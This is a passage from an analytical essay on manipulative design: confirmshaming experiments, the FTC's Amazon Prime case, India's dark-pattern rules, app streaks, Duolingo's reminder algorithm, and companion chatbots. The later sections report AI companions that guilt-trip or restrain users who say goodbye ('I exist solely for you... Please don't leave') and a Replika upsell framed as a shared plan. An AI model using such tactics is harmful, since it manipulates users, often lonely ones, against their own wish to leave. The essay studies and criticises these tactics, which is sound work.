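To count dark patterns, Mathur and colleagues wrote software that simulated online shopping. They started with about 361,000 popular websites, used a commercial classifier to identify the shops, and kept those in English. One program searched these shops for product pages and found 53,180 on 11,286 sites. Another opened each page, chose a size or colour where necessary, added the product to the basket and tried to reach the checkout without buying anything, saving the visible text along the way.

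This produced about 13 million fragments of text, or 1.3 million after the team removed duplicates. Software sorted the fragments into 10,277 clusters of similar wording, and one researcher picked out 1,768 clusters that might contain a dark pattern. Two researchers then examined 200 of these and mostly agreed on what counted, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). One of them then examined the rest.

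They found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 sites, about 11 percent of those they checked. Confirmshaming accounted for 169 of these, on 164 sites, so about one shop in seventy used it. False or exaggerated urgency was much more common, with low-stock messages on 581 sites and countdown timers on 361. But confirmshaming was far more common than some better-known tricks, such as adding an unrequested product to the basket, which only seven shops did.

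One in seventy is a minimum. The software examined product, basket and checkout pages but not home pages, where shops may well ask visitors for an email address. When the team tested it on 100 product pages, it reached the checkout from only 66. The sorting method also worked best on wording that many shops shared. It helped that many shaming buttons begin with "No thanks", but the method could easily have missed a shop that used unusual wording.

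Popular shopping sites were more likely to have dark patterns of some kind. If that also holds for confirmshaming, the share of shoppers who encounter it is higher than the share of shops that use it.

The Princeton-led crawl used a list of shops from August 2018, and later surveys don't update its results well. In early 2024, consumer authorities in the International Consumer Protection and Enforcement Network inspected 642 websites and apps that sold subscriptions and found at least one dark pattern on about three-quarters of them. That figure covers all types of dark patterns and a different kind of business, so it can't show whether shaming has become more common since the crawl.

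### An offer of data protection

Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz, of the University of Chicago Law School, measured how such buttons affect people's choices. *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021) reports their two large experiments, with samples chosen to resemble the American adult population.

In the earlier experiment, people took what seemed to be a survey about privacy. At the end, they read that their answers showed unusual concern about privacy, and that the researchers had used their details to arrange a data protection plan with a partner company. The plan would be free for six months and then cost either $2.99 or $8.99 a month. Participants learned only afterwards that the plan didn't exist, so they decided whether to accept it believing that it would cost them money.

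The control group could simply accept or decline. People who got the mild dark patterns saw an accept button marked as recommended and a button for "other options", with no plain way to refuse. If they looked at the other options, they had to either take the plan or state that they did not want to protect their data or credit history. Those who still refused had to pick a reason from a list, which included having nothing to hide and not believing that identity theft could happen to them. Confirmshaming was therefore a large part of the mild version, but that version also included a recommendation and some extra clicking.

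In the aggressive version, people who kept refusing also had to read screens about identity theft, which they couldn't leave until a timer ran out. They then had to answer a question worded so awkwardly that it was hard to tell which button meant no.

In the control group, 11.3 percent of people (73 of 644) accepted the plan. The mild version raised the rate to 25.8 percent (155 of 600), and the aggressive version raised it to 41.9 percent (217 of 518). Another 65 people in the aggressive group abandoned the survey. Counting all of them as refusals lowers that group's rate to about 37 percent, still more than three times the control group's.

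Tripling the monthly price had no detectable effect on whether people who had been shown dark patterns accepted the plan. Luguri and Strahilevitz concluded that the design of the choice, not the price, drove the decision. Many people seem not to have weighed the plan against its price at all, since a higher price should have put off some of those who did, even if the dark patterns made refusing a little uncomfortable.

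Participants who saw the aggressive version reported a worse mood than the control group, but those who saw the mild version did not. A company that used the mild version would therefore have more than doubled its sales without measurably worsening customers' moods. That may make the mild version more worrying for consumers, because the risk of annoying customers gives a firm some reason to stop using the aggressive one.

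Less educated participants were more susceptible than well-educated ones to the mild version. This suggested that dark patterns mostly harm people who are already at a disadvantage, but later evidence is less clear. In *Dark Patterns and Consumer Vulnerability* (2023), Amit Zac and colleagues tested other dark patterns and found that people in every group were susceptible, with only weak evidence that education, income or age made much difference.

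### The shaming button by itself

The mild version combined several tactics, so it couldn't show how much of the increase came from shame. Luguri and Strahilevitz later made much the same offer to several thousand new people and tested the tactics separately.

With confirmshaming, 120 of 612 people (19.6 percent) accepted, compared with 191 of 1,289 (14.8 percent) without it. The gap of 4.8 percentage points has a standard error of about 1.9 points, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 1 to 8.5 points. The button probably increased acceptance, but the true effect could be negligible or nearly twice as large as the measured one.

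By the best estimate, a company with a thousand visitors would make 196 sales with a shaming decline button and 148 with a plain one. That is about a third more, and changing the wording costs nothing. The other 804 visitors would read the shaming refusal and choose it anyway. The wording would persuade about one in eighteen of the 852 people who would have refused a plain offer, which is roughly what one would expect if shame sways only people who were close to indifferent.

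Hiding the cost in less noticeable print roughly doubled acceptance, and trick questions and obstruction were also among the most effective tactics. Confirmshaming worked moderately well, as did telling people that many others had signed up. Messages urging people to act now had no detectable effect, although the crawl had found countdown timers on more than twice as many shops as shaming buttons. Either businesses don't choose their tactics only by what works in experiments, or urgency works better for selling retail goods than for selling data protection.

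A decline button that shames users works only on people who read it, while more effective tactics can catch people who overlook a price or misread a question.

Shame may not account for all of the 4.8 points. A refusal that mentions unprotected data also reminds people of a danger, and some may have accepted because the reminder frightened them or struck them as a fair point. In the earlier experiment, at least, people had also just been told that they cared unusually strongly about privacy, so refusing meant contradicting a flattering description of themselves. "No thanks, I hate fun & games" mentions no danger and contradicts nothing people believe about themselves, so it may well have less effect.

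### Null results and lost trust

Some experiments with dark patterns have found no effect. Paul Graßl and colleagues, in *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2021), showed people requests for permission to track them online, with and without designs that favoured agreeing. Most people agreed to everything, whatever the design. The study didn't test shaming, but its result suggests a limit that would apply there too. When nearly everyone agrees out of habit, or nearly everyone is sure to refuse, a shaming button has few people left to sway. A test in either situation could find no effect even if the button works on people who are undecided.

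Familiarity could weaken the effect too. Luguri and Strahilevitz's participants saw the wording once, in a survey they had no reason to distrust. Someone who shops online every week may have seen fifty such buttons and may no longer read past "No thanks".

Damage to a company's reputation is harder to measure, since a customer's opinion of a shop develops over months. Christian Voigt, Stephan Schlögl and Aleksander Groth tried to measure it in *Dark Patterns in Online Shopping* (2021). They built two versions of an invented online shop, one with five kinds of dark pattern and one with none, and had 204 people shop for a particular product in one or the other. Those who used the manipulative shop were more annoyed, and people who were more annoyed trusted the brand less. The experiment can't show how much of the annoyance each tactic caused, or how existing customers would react, since the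 shop was new to everyone.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with the good mood of Luguri and Strahilevitz's mild group. Luguri and Strahilevitz asked people how they felt, while Voigt and his colleagues asked about a brand. A person can be untroubled by a rudely worded button and still think less of the shop.

### The Amazon Prime case

The FTC sued Amazon in June 2023, alleging that it had enrolled millions of people in Prime without their consent and made it hard to cancel. The agency also accused Amazon of confirmshaming. According to the advertising lawyers' network GALA, the FTC defined this as a design that "uses emotive wording around the disfavored option to guilt users". The public version of the complaint blacked out the specific examples, so it is unclear which wordings the agency meant.

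The law behind the case, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, requires companies that sell automatically renewing subscriptions to disclose the terms clearly before taking payment details, get the customer's informed consent, and provide a simple way to cancel. These requirements have little to do with emotion, so a company could meet them all and still insult customers who decline.

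Shortly before the trial, Judge John Chun ruled in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order* (2025) that Amazon had broken the law by collecting payment details before disclosing Prime's terms. He noted that on one version of the page, customers could continue without joining only by clicking "No thanks, I do not want FREE delivery". But he left a jury to decide whether the pages were clear and whether customers had consented, because both sides had evidence that could persuade a reasonable person. Amazon, for example, had evidence that shoppers who see a "No Thanks" link beside a bright button for a free trial probably understand what the button does.

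The trial began on 22 September 2025, and the parties settled on its fourth day, before the jury reached a verdict, according to *FTC Settles with Amazon Over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025), a summary by the law firm Goodwin. Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, which the FTC expected to cover about 35 million people. Amazon neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

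The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalty Judgment* (2025) requires Amazon to give customers a clear option to decline, and cites "no thanks, I don't want free shipping" as wording that fails this requirement. The button for joining must mention Prime, as in "Join Prime". The two requirements fix the gaps in the 2018 pair of answers, neither of which mentioned the subscription.

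Reason's *Amazon Is Being Forced To Pay $2.5 Billion for Making It Easier* (2025), an article in a libertarian magazine, mocked the idea that Americans couldn't work out what the old button meant. Amazon had likewise argued that its designs were clear to most customers and met or exceeded industry standards, Fortune (2025) reported. They have a point about the decline link, since few people who clicked it can have expected to join anything. The orange button was more likely to confuse customers, because it offered shipping but signed them up for a subscription. The other objection to the decline link is that customers may dislike having to press it even when they understand exactly what it does.

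The order deals only with clarity, so it probably doesn't forbid a clearly worded button such as "No, I won't join Prime, I enjoy waiting for parcels". The refunds also exclude anyone who joined knowingly because refusing felt foolish and then used the free delivery every week. Customers who joined through one of the disputed pages and used no more than three Prime benefits in any year get up to $51 automatically. Others who made little use of Prime can claim if they joined unintentionally or tried to cancel and failed.

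The size of the settlement also doesn't show how much the wording mattered, because Amazon's opponents were attacking hidden prices, unequal buttons and a long cancellation process too. These resemble the tactics that proved stronger in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment. The unequal buttons may even have weakened the effect of the shaming, because customers who overlooked the small blue link never read its wording.

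### India's guidelines

India has banned confirmshaming by name. The Central Consumer Protection Authority's *Guidelines for Prevention and Regulation of Dark Patterns, 2023* (2023) took effect on 30 November 2023. They list thirteen dark patterns, up from ten in the government's September draft, according to Deloitte's *Tax alert* (2023). They apply to sellers and advertisers as well as to platforms that offer goods or services in India.

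The guidelines define "confirm shaming" as using words, video, audio or other means to create fear, shame, ridicule or guilt, so that the user buys something or keeps a subscription. This definition covers more than buttons, and might include a chatbot that pleads with customers not to leave. Mondaq, a site that publishes lawyers' articles, gives the example of a flight-booking platform where customers who decline insurance have to choose "I will stay unsecured". As with Amazon's link, the statement may be untrue, since a traveller may already have insurance through a bank card or employer.

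Vikaspedia's *The Guidelines for Prevention and Regulation of Dark Patterns, 2023* quotes a general definition of a dark pattern as a design meant to "mislead or trick users" into something they didn't intend or want. The same guidelines also list shaming as a dark pattern, so a regulator who relies on the list doesn't have to show that customers misunderstood the button. This weakens a defence that a seller could base on the general definition, that an open insult misleads nobody.

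The Indian definition concerns only purchases and subscriptions made for commercial gain, so a free health service that shamed smokers into quitting would probably fall outside it.

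## Streaks, reminders and affection scores

Unlike a shaming button, which works only when a customer refuses an offer, a streak gives people a reason to come back every day. That reason grows stronger the longer the streak lasts. Marketing researchers Jackie Silverman of the University of Delaware and Alixandra Barasch of the University of Colorado Boulder documented 101 apps with built-in streaks, including Snapchat, Candy Crush Saga and Wordle, according to Scientific American. The best-known example is Duolingo, a language-learning app whose users keep their streak by finishing at least one lesson a day.

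### Day 1 and day 200

Suppose a woman learning Spanish comes home tired. A lesson would teach her a little, but sleep is worth two dollars more to her. On her first day with the app she has no streak to lose, so she goes to bed. On day 200 she is just as tired, but skipping the lesson would end a 199-day streak. If losing it would bother her as much as losing five dollars, she does the lesson, and she would do it even if it taught her nothing.

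The reward for extending a streak shrinks as the streak grows. Going from one day to two doubles the count, while going from 199 to 200 adds half a percent, which may be why apps celebrate round numbers. Meanwhile, the user has more to lose each day. A streak therefore starts out mostly as a reward and becomes a threat, even though the app's rules don't change. The user also always knows what the next day will bring, unlike with a slot machine.

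Duolingo users can escape the dilemma by spending the app's own currency on a "streak freeze", which keeps the count intact if they miss a day, as Barasch and Silverman explain in INSEAD Knowledge's *Consumer Streaks Are Motivating*. If a freeze costs the tired learner the equivalent of one dollar and she would pay two to avoid the lesson, she should buy the freeze and sleep. But if she had no streak, she could have gone to bed without paying. The freeze relieves a worry that the streak created, which makes it a milder version of charging players to keep their progress in a game. It also has an innocent use, because without exceptions most long streaks would end through illness, missed connections or other events unrelated to the learner's commitment.

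### What a broken count does

UDaily's *Lerner research sheds light on the psychology behind streaks* traces Silverman and Barasch's interest in streaks to a trip to a brewery. Silverman's husband had been using an app to record every craft beer he drank, but that day he didn't bother because he had forgotten the week before. The beer tasted the same, so the two researchers wondered why one gap in the record should matter.

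*On or Off Track* (Silverman and Barasch, 2022) reports seven experiments on more than 4,000 people, counting three consecutive repetitions as a streak. In one experiment, everyone did the same three strength exercises and logged them in an app, then did a fourth. The app told some of them that it had not logged the fourth. Although everyone knew they had done four in a row, 66.23 percent of those whose log showed an intact streak went on to another strength exercise, compared with 57.86 percent of those whose log showed a broken one.

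In another experiment, some people could keep a streak going with either of two games, while others had to stick to one. Among people who had played the same games, those whose streak was intact under the rules were much more motivated. In a third experiment, people tried out an app for learning Portuguese and Hawaiian. When the app drew attention to their run of Portuguese questions, people with an unbroken run were more likely to continue, and people with a broken run were less likely to.

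Silverman and Barasch conclude that keeping the streak becomes a goal separate from getting fit or learning a language. Someone who misses a day then fails at both the lesson and the streak. Consistent with this, a break discouraged people more when they blamed themselves than when they could blame the app, and less when they had a chance to repair the streak. Almost half of the participants were willing to do something they disliked, such as watching an advertisement, to keep or repair a streak.

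The Portuguese experiment is the most useful for judging whether streaks increase practice overall, because it included people whose streaks the app did not highlight. Highlighting helped while the streak lasted and did harm once it broke. If, to use invented figures, it raised the chance of practising by five percentage points on an ordinary day and lowered it by ten on a day after a break, an app would gain only if ordinary days were more than twice as common as days after a break. That explains why Silverman and Barasch, writing in INSEAD Knowledge, advise companies to avoid announcing broken streaks, count weeks instead of days, accept part of the blame for a break and offer repairs. Learners may be grateful for all of this, but a company that earns money from repairs also has a reason to keep breaks painful, and people's willingness to watch advertisements shows roughly what it could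 charge.

The experiments are limited evidence about the woman on day 200. Most of them tested only a handful of actions in an imitation app, while she has kept going for more than half a year. In the exercise experiment, the alternative to a fifth strength exercise was a different kind of exercise rather than no exercise. The log changed which exercise people chose, but they didn't need to do five of the same kind in a row to get fit.

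### How Duolingo picks its reminders

The threat of losing a streak only works on people who remember they have one, so Duolingo sends daily reminders, many of them from its cartoon characters. Deconstructor of Fun, a games-industry site, shows one in which Lily tells the user that it would be "a bummer to lose that 36 day streak", and another in which Oscar complains to his diary that his apprentice is ignoring him again. Duolingo admits in a blog post that most people who swipe such a message away have "probably felt a bit guilty".

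Staff write the texts, and software decides who gets which. Until about 2019, the software chose at random from texts that had done well in tests. Kevin Yancey and Burr Settles, two researchers at Duolingo, then built a replacement, which they published in 2020 as "A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications". A *bandit algorithm* chooses repeatedly among the same options and learns from the results which ones work best. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a term for a slot machine, and the company's blog post explains the method by imagining a gambler who tries many machines and gradually favours the ones that pay out most. In this comparison, the gambler is Duolingo's software and the payout is a completed lesson, whereas writers on persuasive technology usually compare the user to a gambler.

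Yancey and Settles began with the results of about 200 million reminders sent over roughly five weeks. Duolingo later released the data, which record whether each person practised within two hours. A simple success rate would have misled the algorithm, because a text about a long streak can go only to people with long streaks, and most of them would practise anyway. The method therefore compares people who were eligible for a text and received it with people who were eligible and received something else:

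*s* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₀

Here *p*₁ is the share of learners who practised after getting the message, and *p*₀ is the share who practised after getting a different one. If 22 percent practised after Lily's message and 20 percent of similar learners did after a different message, Lily's message scores 0.10. "Sleeping" in the paper's title refers to messages that are unavailable for a particular user on a particular day.

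"Recovering" refers to novelty. A text works best the first time and loses force with repetition, but it regains some of that force after a rest. The algorithm subtracts a penalty from the score of any text the user has seen recently, and the penalty halves after a fixed number of days:

adjusted score = *s* − *g* × 2^(−*d*/*h*)

In this formula, *d* is the number of days since the user last saw the text, *h* is the number of days in which the penalty halves, and *g* is the penalty's starting size. Suppose *g* is 0.08 and *h* is ten days. The score of Lily's message drops from 0.10 to 0.02 just after use and climbs back to 0.06 after ten days. For about two weeks, an unused text with a score of 0.07 ranks above it. The algorithm then makes a weighted random choice that strongly favours high-scoring texts but occasionally picks others, so that it can detect any improvement in them.

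In live tests the new method raised Duolingo's daily users by 0.5 percent and the retention of new users by 2 percent. Small gains were to be expected, since the old method already drew on texts that had won earlier tests. But a 0.5 percent rise adds 5,000 people for every million daily users, and rewording a reminder costs almost nothing. New learners responded most. The company's engineers observed that people with very long streaks tend to finish a lesson whatever message they get. Reminders seem to work mainly in the early weeks, before learners value their streak enough to practice without being reminded.

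None of this shows that disappointed messages work better than plain ones, because the gains come from the whole system for selecting messages. The only successful text the blog post names is a bland one, "Time for [language]", which did very well with learners of Chinese but not with learners of English. A sulkier approach has some anecdotal support. After about a week without a response, Duolingo would send a last message: "These reminders don't seem to be working. We'll stop sending them for now." Luis von Ahn, the company's co-founder, said in a 2023 talk that this brought people back, but he gave no comparison with a neutral farewell.

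The algorithm is rewarded when a user finishes a lesson and isn't penalised when a user feels guilty, so it will send a message more often if it gets people to practise, even if it makes them miserable. According to Duolingo's own account in IEEE Spectrum, *How Duolingo’s AI Learns What You Need to Learn*, the wording now also depends on what has worked on that particular user before. If guilt works on one learner and encouragement on another, a system of this kind will tend to send each of them whichever works.

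### Notifications that behave like people

Duolingo's data record what people did after a message, but not what they thought of it. *Computers as Bad Social Actors* (Alberts, Lyngs and Van Kleek, 2023) examines what people think of messages from any automated system that addresses them as if someone were talking to them, including phone notifications and self-checkout machines.

The study began in August 2022 with a survey of 80 adult smartphone users, mostly in Britain, Canada and Ireland, who described messages whose tone or phrasing had annoyed them. Eleven of them then switched on nearly all their notifications for up to a week and kept a diary of the ones that bothered them, noting why each one did and how they would change it. They made 125 entries in total; one person contributed 24 and another none. The same eleven gave individual interviews and joined small online workshops, where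 they discussed how a therapy chatbot, a children's tutor or a robot carer should speak to people.

Alberts and her colleagues sorted the complaints that involved manipulation or pressure into four tactics.

| Tactic | What the messages are like | Survey respondents who described it | Diary entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing on emotions | Sadness or disappointment, as in "I miss you" | 21% | 10% |
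| Being pushy | Orders, capital letters, constant nagging | 26% | 20% |
| Mothering | The concern of an anxious parent | 8% | 5% |
| Being passive-aggressive | Displeasure by hint or sarcasm | 6% | 0% |

One diarist disliked a Duolingo reminder in which Duo, the company's owl, asked him whether he had three minutes for French, because it created a "sense of obligation". A survey respondent called a message from Lily, another Duolingo character, passive-aggressive. It said Duo had sent her because the user was ignoring him. Another respondent, who felt sad about hurting an app's feelings, objected, "But I WANT to be able to ignore my phone and my stupid apps."

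The researchers asked specifically for bad experiences, so the percentages don't show how common the tactics are. The percentages also depend on how people were asked. Mothering appeared in few survey answers but in six of the eleven interviews, while pushiness, the most frequent of the four in the survey, came up in only one interview. People may find it easier to remember being nagged, and may need a longer conversation to explain why they resent being looked after.

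The study separates these tactics, which it calls social dark patterns, from *anti-patterns*, which are social touches that upset people for reasons the designer didn't foresee. A fitness app told one man that he had reached 73 percent of his step goal on the day he climbed his first mountain. Another participant, who used to drink more than she liked, got an afternoon notification about ordering alcohol. A user of an investing app found its praise ("well done", "good job") off-putting, and others called such treatment patronising. By contrast, the students in Fogg and Nass's guessing game enjoyed compliments they knew to be random, though they had agreed to play a game, whereas the investor was managing money.

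This distinction is useful, but it depends on what the designer expected, and Alberts and colleagues otherwise define dark patterns without regard to intention. Duolingo's method can blur the distinction by turning a misjudged message into an effective means of pressure. A writer may mean Oscar's diary entry as a joke, but some learners may take it as a reproach and practise out of guilt. If enough of them do, the algorithm sends it more often.

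It is unclear how many people the pressure influences. One interviewee said he would resent an app for playing on his feelings and might deliberately not comply, an example of reactance. Others said the tactics didn't persuade them but that companies should stop using them anyway. People are poor judges of what influences them, so these remarks are weak evidence of whether the tactics work.

### Gems, blurred pictures and a score for affection

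Replika, a companion app, combines a streak with a character that users may already be fond of. Joshi and colleagues documented the feature in May 2026. Users who log in every day for a week get a reward, and they can spend the app's gems and coins on clothes for their Replika, furniture for its room, or changes to its looks and personality. The streak only measures how often someone opens the app, whereas Duolingo's measures how often someone practises a language.

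Unlike a number, the prizes can also be given to the companion as presents. In Fogg and Nass's experiment on reciprocity, people repaid a computer that had helped them, whereas a Replika user gives the presents, and a companion with a wardrobe and a furnished room is harder to abandon than a bare chat window. *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns* (Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes virtual gift shops as a way for platforms to make money from users' empathy. Its examples come from interviews and diaries of people who consider themselves in a romantic relationship with an AI, from young people's ChatGPT histories, and from test conversations. One interviewee had noticed that arguments with her companion quickly used up the free messages, after which she had to pay to continue. That gives the company an incentive to allow quarrels, but a few users' accounts can't show that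 any company causes them on purpose.

Replika has also charged for affection more directly. In a 2024 case cited by Joshi and colleagues, it sent a user blurred "romantic selfies" that seemed ready to open. When the user tried to open them, they required the paid version, and the chatbot replied, "Maybe someday we'll upgrade to the pro version together." Joshi and colleagues class this as bait and switch, because the user expected a picture and got a sales pitch. Unlike an ordinary paywall, the message uses the word "together" to present the user's payment as a couple's shared plan, which makes declining a small unkindness. Joshi and colleagues confirm that the login streak existed in 2026, but their evidence for the blurred pictures dates from 2024, and Replika may have dropped them since.

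Variable rewards in these apps come mainly from the conversation. Replies range from dull to delightful, and a user who dislikes one can press a button to generate another, much as a gambler pulls a slot machine's lever again. Yet one of Hiniker's interviewees felt bad when she did this, as a gambler would not, because it seemed to erase what her companion had said. People may keep using an unpredictable companion partly because they hope for a better reply and partly because they feel guilty about discarding the last one. No experiment has yet separated these two motives.

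Ani, an anime-style companion that Elon Musk's company xAI added to its Grok app in July 2025, went further by grading the user. According to press reports and users' accounts from the launch, the app kept an affection score that rose when people were kind, curious or complimentary and fell when they were rude. A high enough score unlocked flirtatious and then sexual behaviour, including more revealing clothes. xAI may have changed or removed the scoring since.

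An affection score depends on how users behave in the conversation, whereas a streak counts only attendance and gives full credit to a bored user who taps through a lesson at midnight. The approval is therefore conditional, like sincere praise, and the program can withdraw it at any moment. Users learn to please a character whose owner sells subscriptions and decides what counts as pleasing, though this arguably teaches good manners too.

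Affection meters are much older than chatbots. Japanese dating games had them in the 1990s, and players saw them as part of the puzzle, like health bars. Anyone who treats Ani the same way has little to complain about. But those games had a script that ended, and the player's own words didn't affect it. Ani's users talked freely, perhaps about their real lives, to a character that stayed available as long as they paid.

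### Keeping one's own resolutions

The best defence of streaks is that people want them. Someone who has resolved to learn Spanish knows she will be tired some evenings, and may welcome something that makes giving up unpleasant. Barasch told CU Boulder (2023) that she considers streaks "a win-win", since people who track an activity are usually pushing themselves to achieve something and the company profits from their return visits. In Carrier Management (2026) she added that streaks and badges turn things people might already want to do into things they really care about. Even specialists who must understand how streaks influence them use them. Katy Milkman, a behavioural scientist who hosts a podcast for the broker Charles Schwab, happily reported a Duolingo streak of 1,065 days.

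Alberts and colleagues accept part of this argument. They would not call a technique dark if people deliberately use it to stick to their own goals. They would object if a mental health app used fear or pressure by default to increase engagement when users had not asked for it. On that view, a strict reminder can be fine for a learner who chose it but wrong for one who only installed the app.

Experiments with money give the defence some support. Marissa Sharif of the Wharton School told Knowledge at Wharton about an experiment in which people repeatedly chose between a work task and something more enjoyable. One group earned a flat three cents each time they chose work. The other started at one cent and earned more as they chose work several times in a row. The rising rate was better at keeping people working. Unlike the number on a streak counter, though, rising pay is a real incentive.

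The clearest evidence about long streaks comes from runners, many of whom run every day for years without any company's encouragement. *Look, over there! A streaker!*, a set of interviews with such runners, treats the streak as a way to form a habit, in which the runner starts by setting a minimum that counts as a run. *The dark side of streaking* (2026) studied runners whose long streaks had ended and found that many had kept them going for long periods despite injury. When their streaks ended, some felt relief, but others felt sad or angry, and a few of the most attached went on grieving. Even so, most runners who were physically able started a new streak, and others still ran three or four days a week.

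So the streak had mostly helped these people do what they wanted, though it also led to some injuries that a day off might have prevented. They are a favourable sample, since they had chosen the practice, liked running and had already kept it up for a long time. Such a study would miss people who lost a streak in the second week and never ran again.

The runners' injuries also illustrate a problem that Silverman and Barasch's theory raises for the defence. If the streak becomes a goal in itself, people may keep it going after it stops helping them reach their original goal. A learner short of time may repeat an easy lesson to preserve the count, when a harder one would teach her more. The Decision Lab's *Streak Creep* also reports a finding by Jordan Etkin, a marketing researcher at Duke University, that people do more of an activity when they track it but may enjoy it less. Doing more with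 less enjoyment may be worthwhile for dental exercises but not for a hobby.

Runners who keep a streak on their own can settle these conflicts themselves by deciding that a mile counts or that illness excuses a day, and nobody earns anything from the decision. An app's users must follow the company's rules, including the price it sets for an exception. Joshi and colleagues therefore ask that game-like features come with controls, a way to opt out and a plain statement of their purpose. A learner could then keep the streak count but turn off the owl's reminders.

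The defence is weakest for companion apps. Some people may well resolve to talk to Replika every day, perhaps to practise conversation or to get through a lonely winter, and a login streak would help them do it. But they would presumably hope to need the app less over time, and neither a login reward nor an affection score rewards them for that.

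## Companion apps that answer a goodbye with guilt

A login streak gives people a reason to open a companion app, but it can't keep them there. Some users say goodbye before they leave, as they would to a person, which gives the app a warning that a shop's website rarely gets. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a Harvard Business School working paper, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how companion chatbots respond, looking for *farewell tactics*, emotionally loaded replies to a user who has just said goodbye.

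People normally end a conversation by saying goodbye to each other, and leaving before the other person has said it back feels rude. If a chatbot answers a goodbye with anything else, the user has to either reply or walk out on what feels like a person.

### How often users say goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues first checked whether users say goodbye to chatbots, since anyone can close an app without a word. They searched three collections of conversations for 60 common farewells, including misspellings and abbreviations such as "gtg". At least one appeared in 23.2 percent of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, a chatbot that has been online since 2008. The same was true of 11.5 percent of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a newer companion app for well-being, and 11.8 percent of 2,198 conversations from the team's earlier study of loneliness.

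Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations, and more than half of the longest included one. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that more engaged users are especially likely to say goodbye. Part of the increase may be an artefact, because the software searched whole conversations and longer ones offer more chances for a match. Most conversations ended without a goodbye, so a farewell tactic can affect only a minority of them, though it probably reaches many of the heaviest users.

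### An audit of six apps

De Freitas and colleagues tested how six commercial apps from the Google Play Store respond to goodbyes. The apps were PolyBuzz, Talkie, Character.ai, Chai, Replika and Flourish. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four messages with a companion. The researchers' script then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now" and saved the reply. They did this 200 times per app. The paper's abstract calls these 1,200 goodbyes "real farewells", although the apps were replying to a simulated user.

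Two of the researchers read the replies and agreed almost every time on which were manipulative. They classed 59 percent of PolyBuzz's replies as manipulative, 57 percent of Talkie's, 31 percent of Replika's, 26.5 percent of Character.ai's, 13.5 percent of Chai's and none of Flourish's.

The study's headline figure, 37.4 percent, is the average for the five apps other than Flourish. Including Flourish lowers it to 31.2 percent. De Freitas and colleagues write "nearly half" in their closing discussion, but their counts don't support that.

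They sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. The examples below, some shortened, come from their later experiment, except for the last tactic, which they didn't test.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?", followed by a complaint that the two had only begun to get acquainted | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
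| Emotional pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?", followed by a complaint that the user hasn't answered | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% |
| Physical or coercive restraint | The character grabs the user's arm and says "No, you're not going." | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on as if the user had not said it. | 3% |

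The shares add up to more than 100 percent, presumably because some replies combined tactics.

"Emotional neglect" is a confusing name because the chatbot poses as the neglected party. Of the tactics, this one appeals most directly to guilt, since it tells users that they are hurting someone. It made up 21 percent of the manipulative replies, or about 8 percent of the replies to all farewells on the five apps.

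Premature exit, the most common tactic, is also the mildest. A host might say much the same to a guest who is leaving early, and nobody would call the host manipulative. Even when every reply that used this tactic is left out, a quarter of the farewells on the five apps still got a manipulative answer.

Role-play may account for some of the rest. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters at random, which can include jealous lovers and villains. Users who choose such characters may want them to resist a goodbye. Role-play can't explain Replika's 31 percent, because Replika gives each user a single companion, which the company advertises as one "who cares".

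All these replies came after only four exchanges, too few for an attachment to form, so the apps seem to use these tactics routinely, not only with devoted users.

### What people did after the reply

An audit can't show whether such replies keep people talking. In May 2025 De Freitas and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,161 people, recruited online and paid three dollars each. Participants chatted for fifteen minutes with Jessie, a companion they had built on GPT-4. A pop-up window then told participants to say goodbye and offered three wordings. Jessie answered either with a friendly goodbye or with one of the first five replies in the table, chosen at random. Participants could then press a button to end the conversation or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

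The table shows the averages for what people did after Jessie's reply, with comparisons to the friendly goodbye in brackets.

| Jessie's reply | Messages sent | Seconds spent | Words written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 2.5 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 (4.0 times) | 42 (2.6 times) | 9.9 (4.0 times) |
| Premature exit | 0.98 (4.3 times) | 43 (2.7 times) | 10.5 (4.2 times) |
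| Emotional pressure to respond | 1.46 (6.3 times) | 55 (3.5 times) | 13.8 (5.6 times) |
| Physical or coercive restraint | 1.59 (6.9 times) | 63 (4.0 times) | 16.1 (6.5 times) |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 (15.7 times) | 98 (6.1 times) | 17.4 (7.0 times) |

All five tactics had a statistically clear effect on all three measures. De Freitas and colleagues write in their abstract that manipulative farewells raise engagement "by up to 14×". That figure comes from the number of messages people sent after Jessie hinted that she had one more thing to say. They sent 15.7 times as many as after a friendly goodbye, or 14.7 times more, which the researchers seem to have rounded down. The other headline figures, six times more words and five times longer, come from the same hint.

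So the most quoted number does not come from the guilt messages. When Jessie pleaded that she existed solely for the user, people sent four times as many messages as after a friendly goodbye, but that was still less than one message each, and they stayed 26 seconds longer. The ratio looks large because hardly anyone replied to the friendly goodbye, which wished them a peaceful day. The numbers also varied widely between participants, so a few talkative people probably account for much of the average.

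People who got the hint wrote more but shorter messages, about five words each compared with nearly eleven after the plea. A typical answer was "Sure what is it?"

The comparison with a friendly goodbye is weak because a goodbye closes the conversation, while users who are promised one more thing have to write back to hear it. A harmless question, such as which topic the user had liked best, would probably also have drawn more messages than a goodbye, but the experiment didn't include one. The experiment clearly shows that a chatbot can prolong a conversation by not letting it close, but it is less clear how much the emotional wording adds, especially since the least emotional of the five replies worked best.

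### Anger, curiosity and good manners

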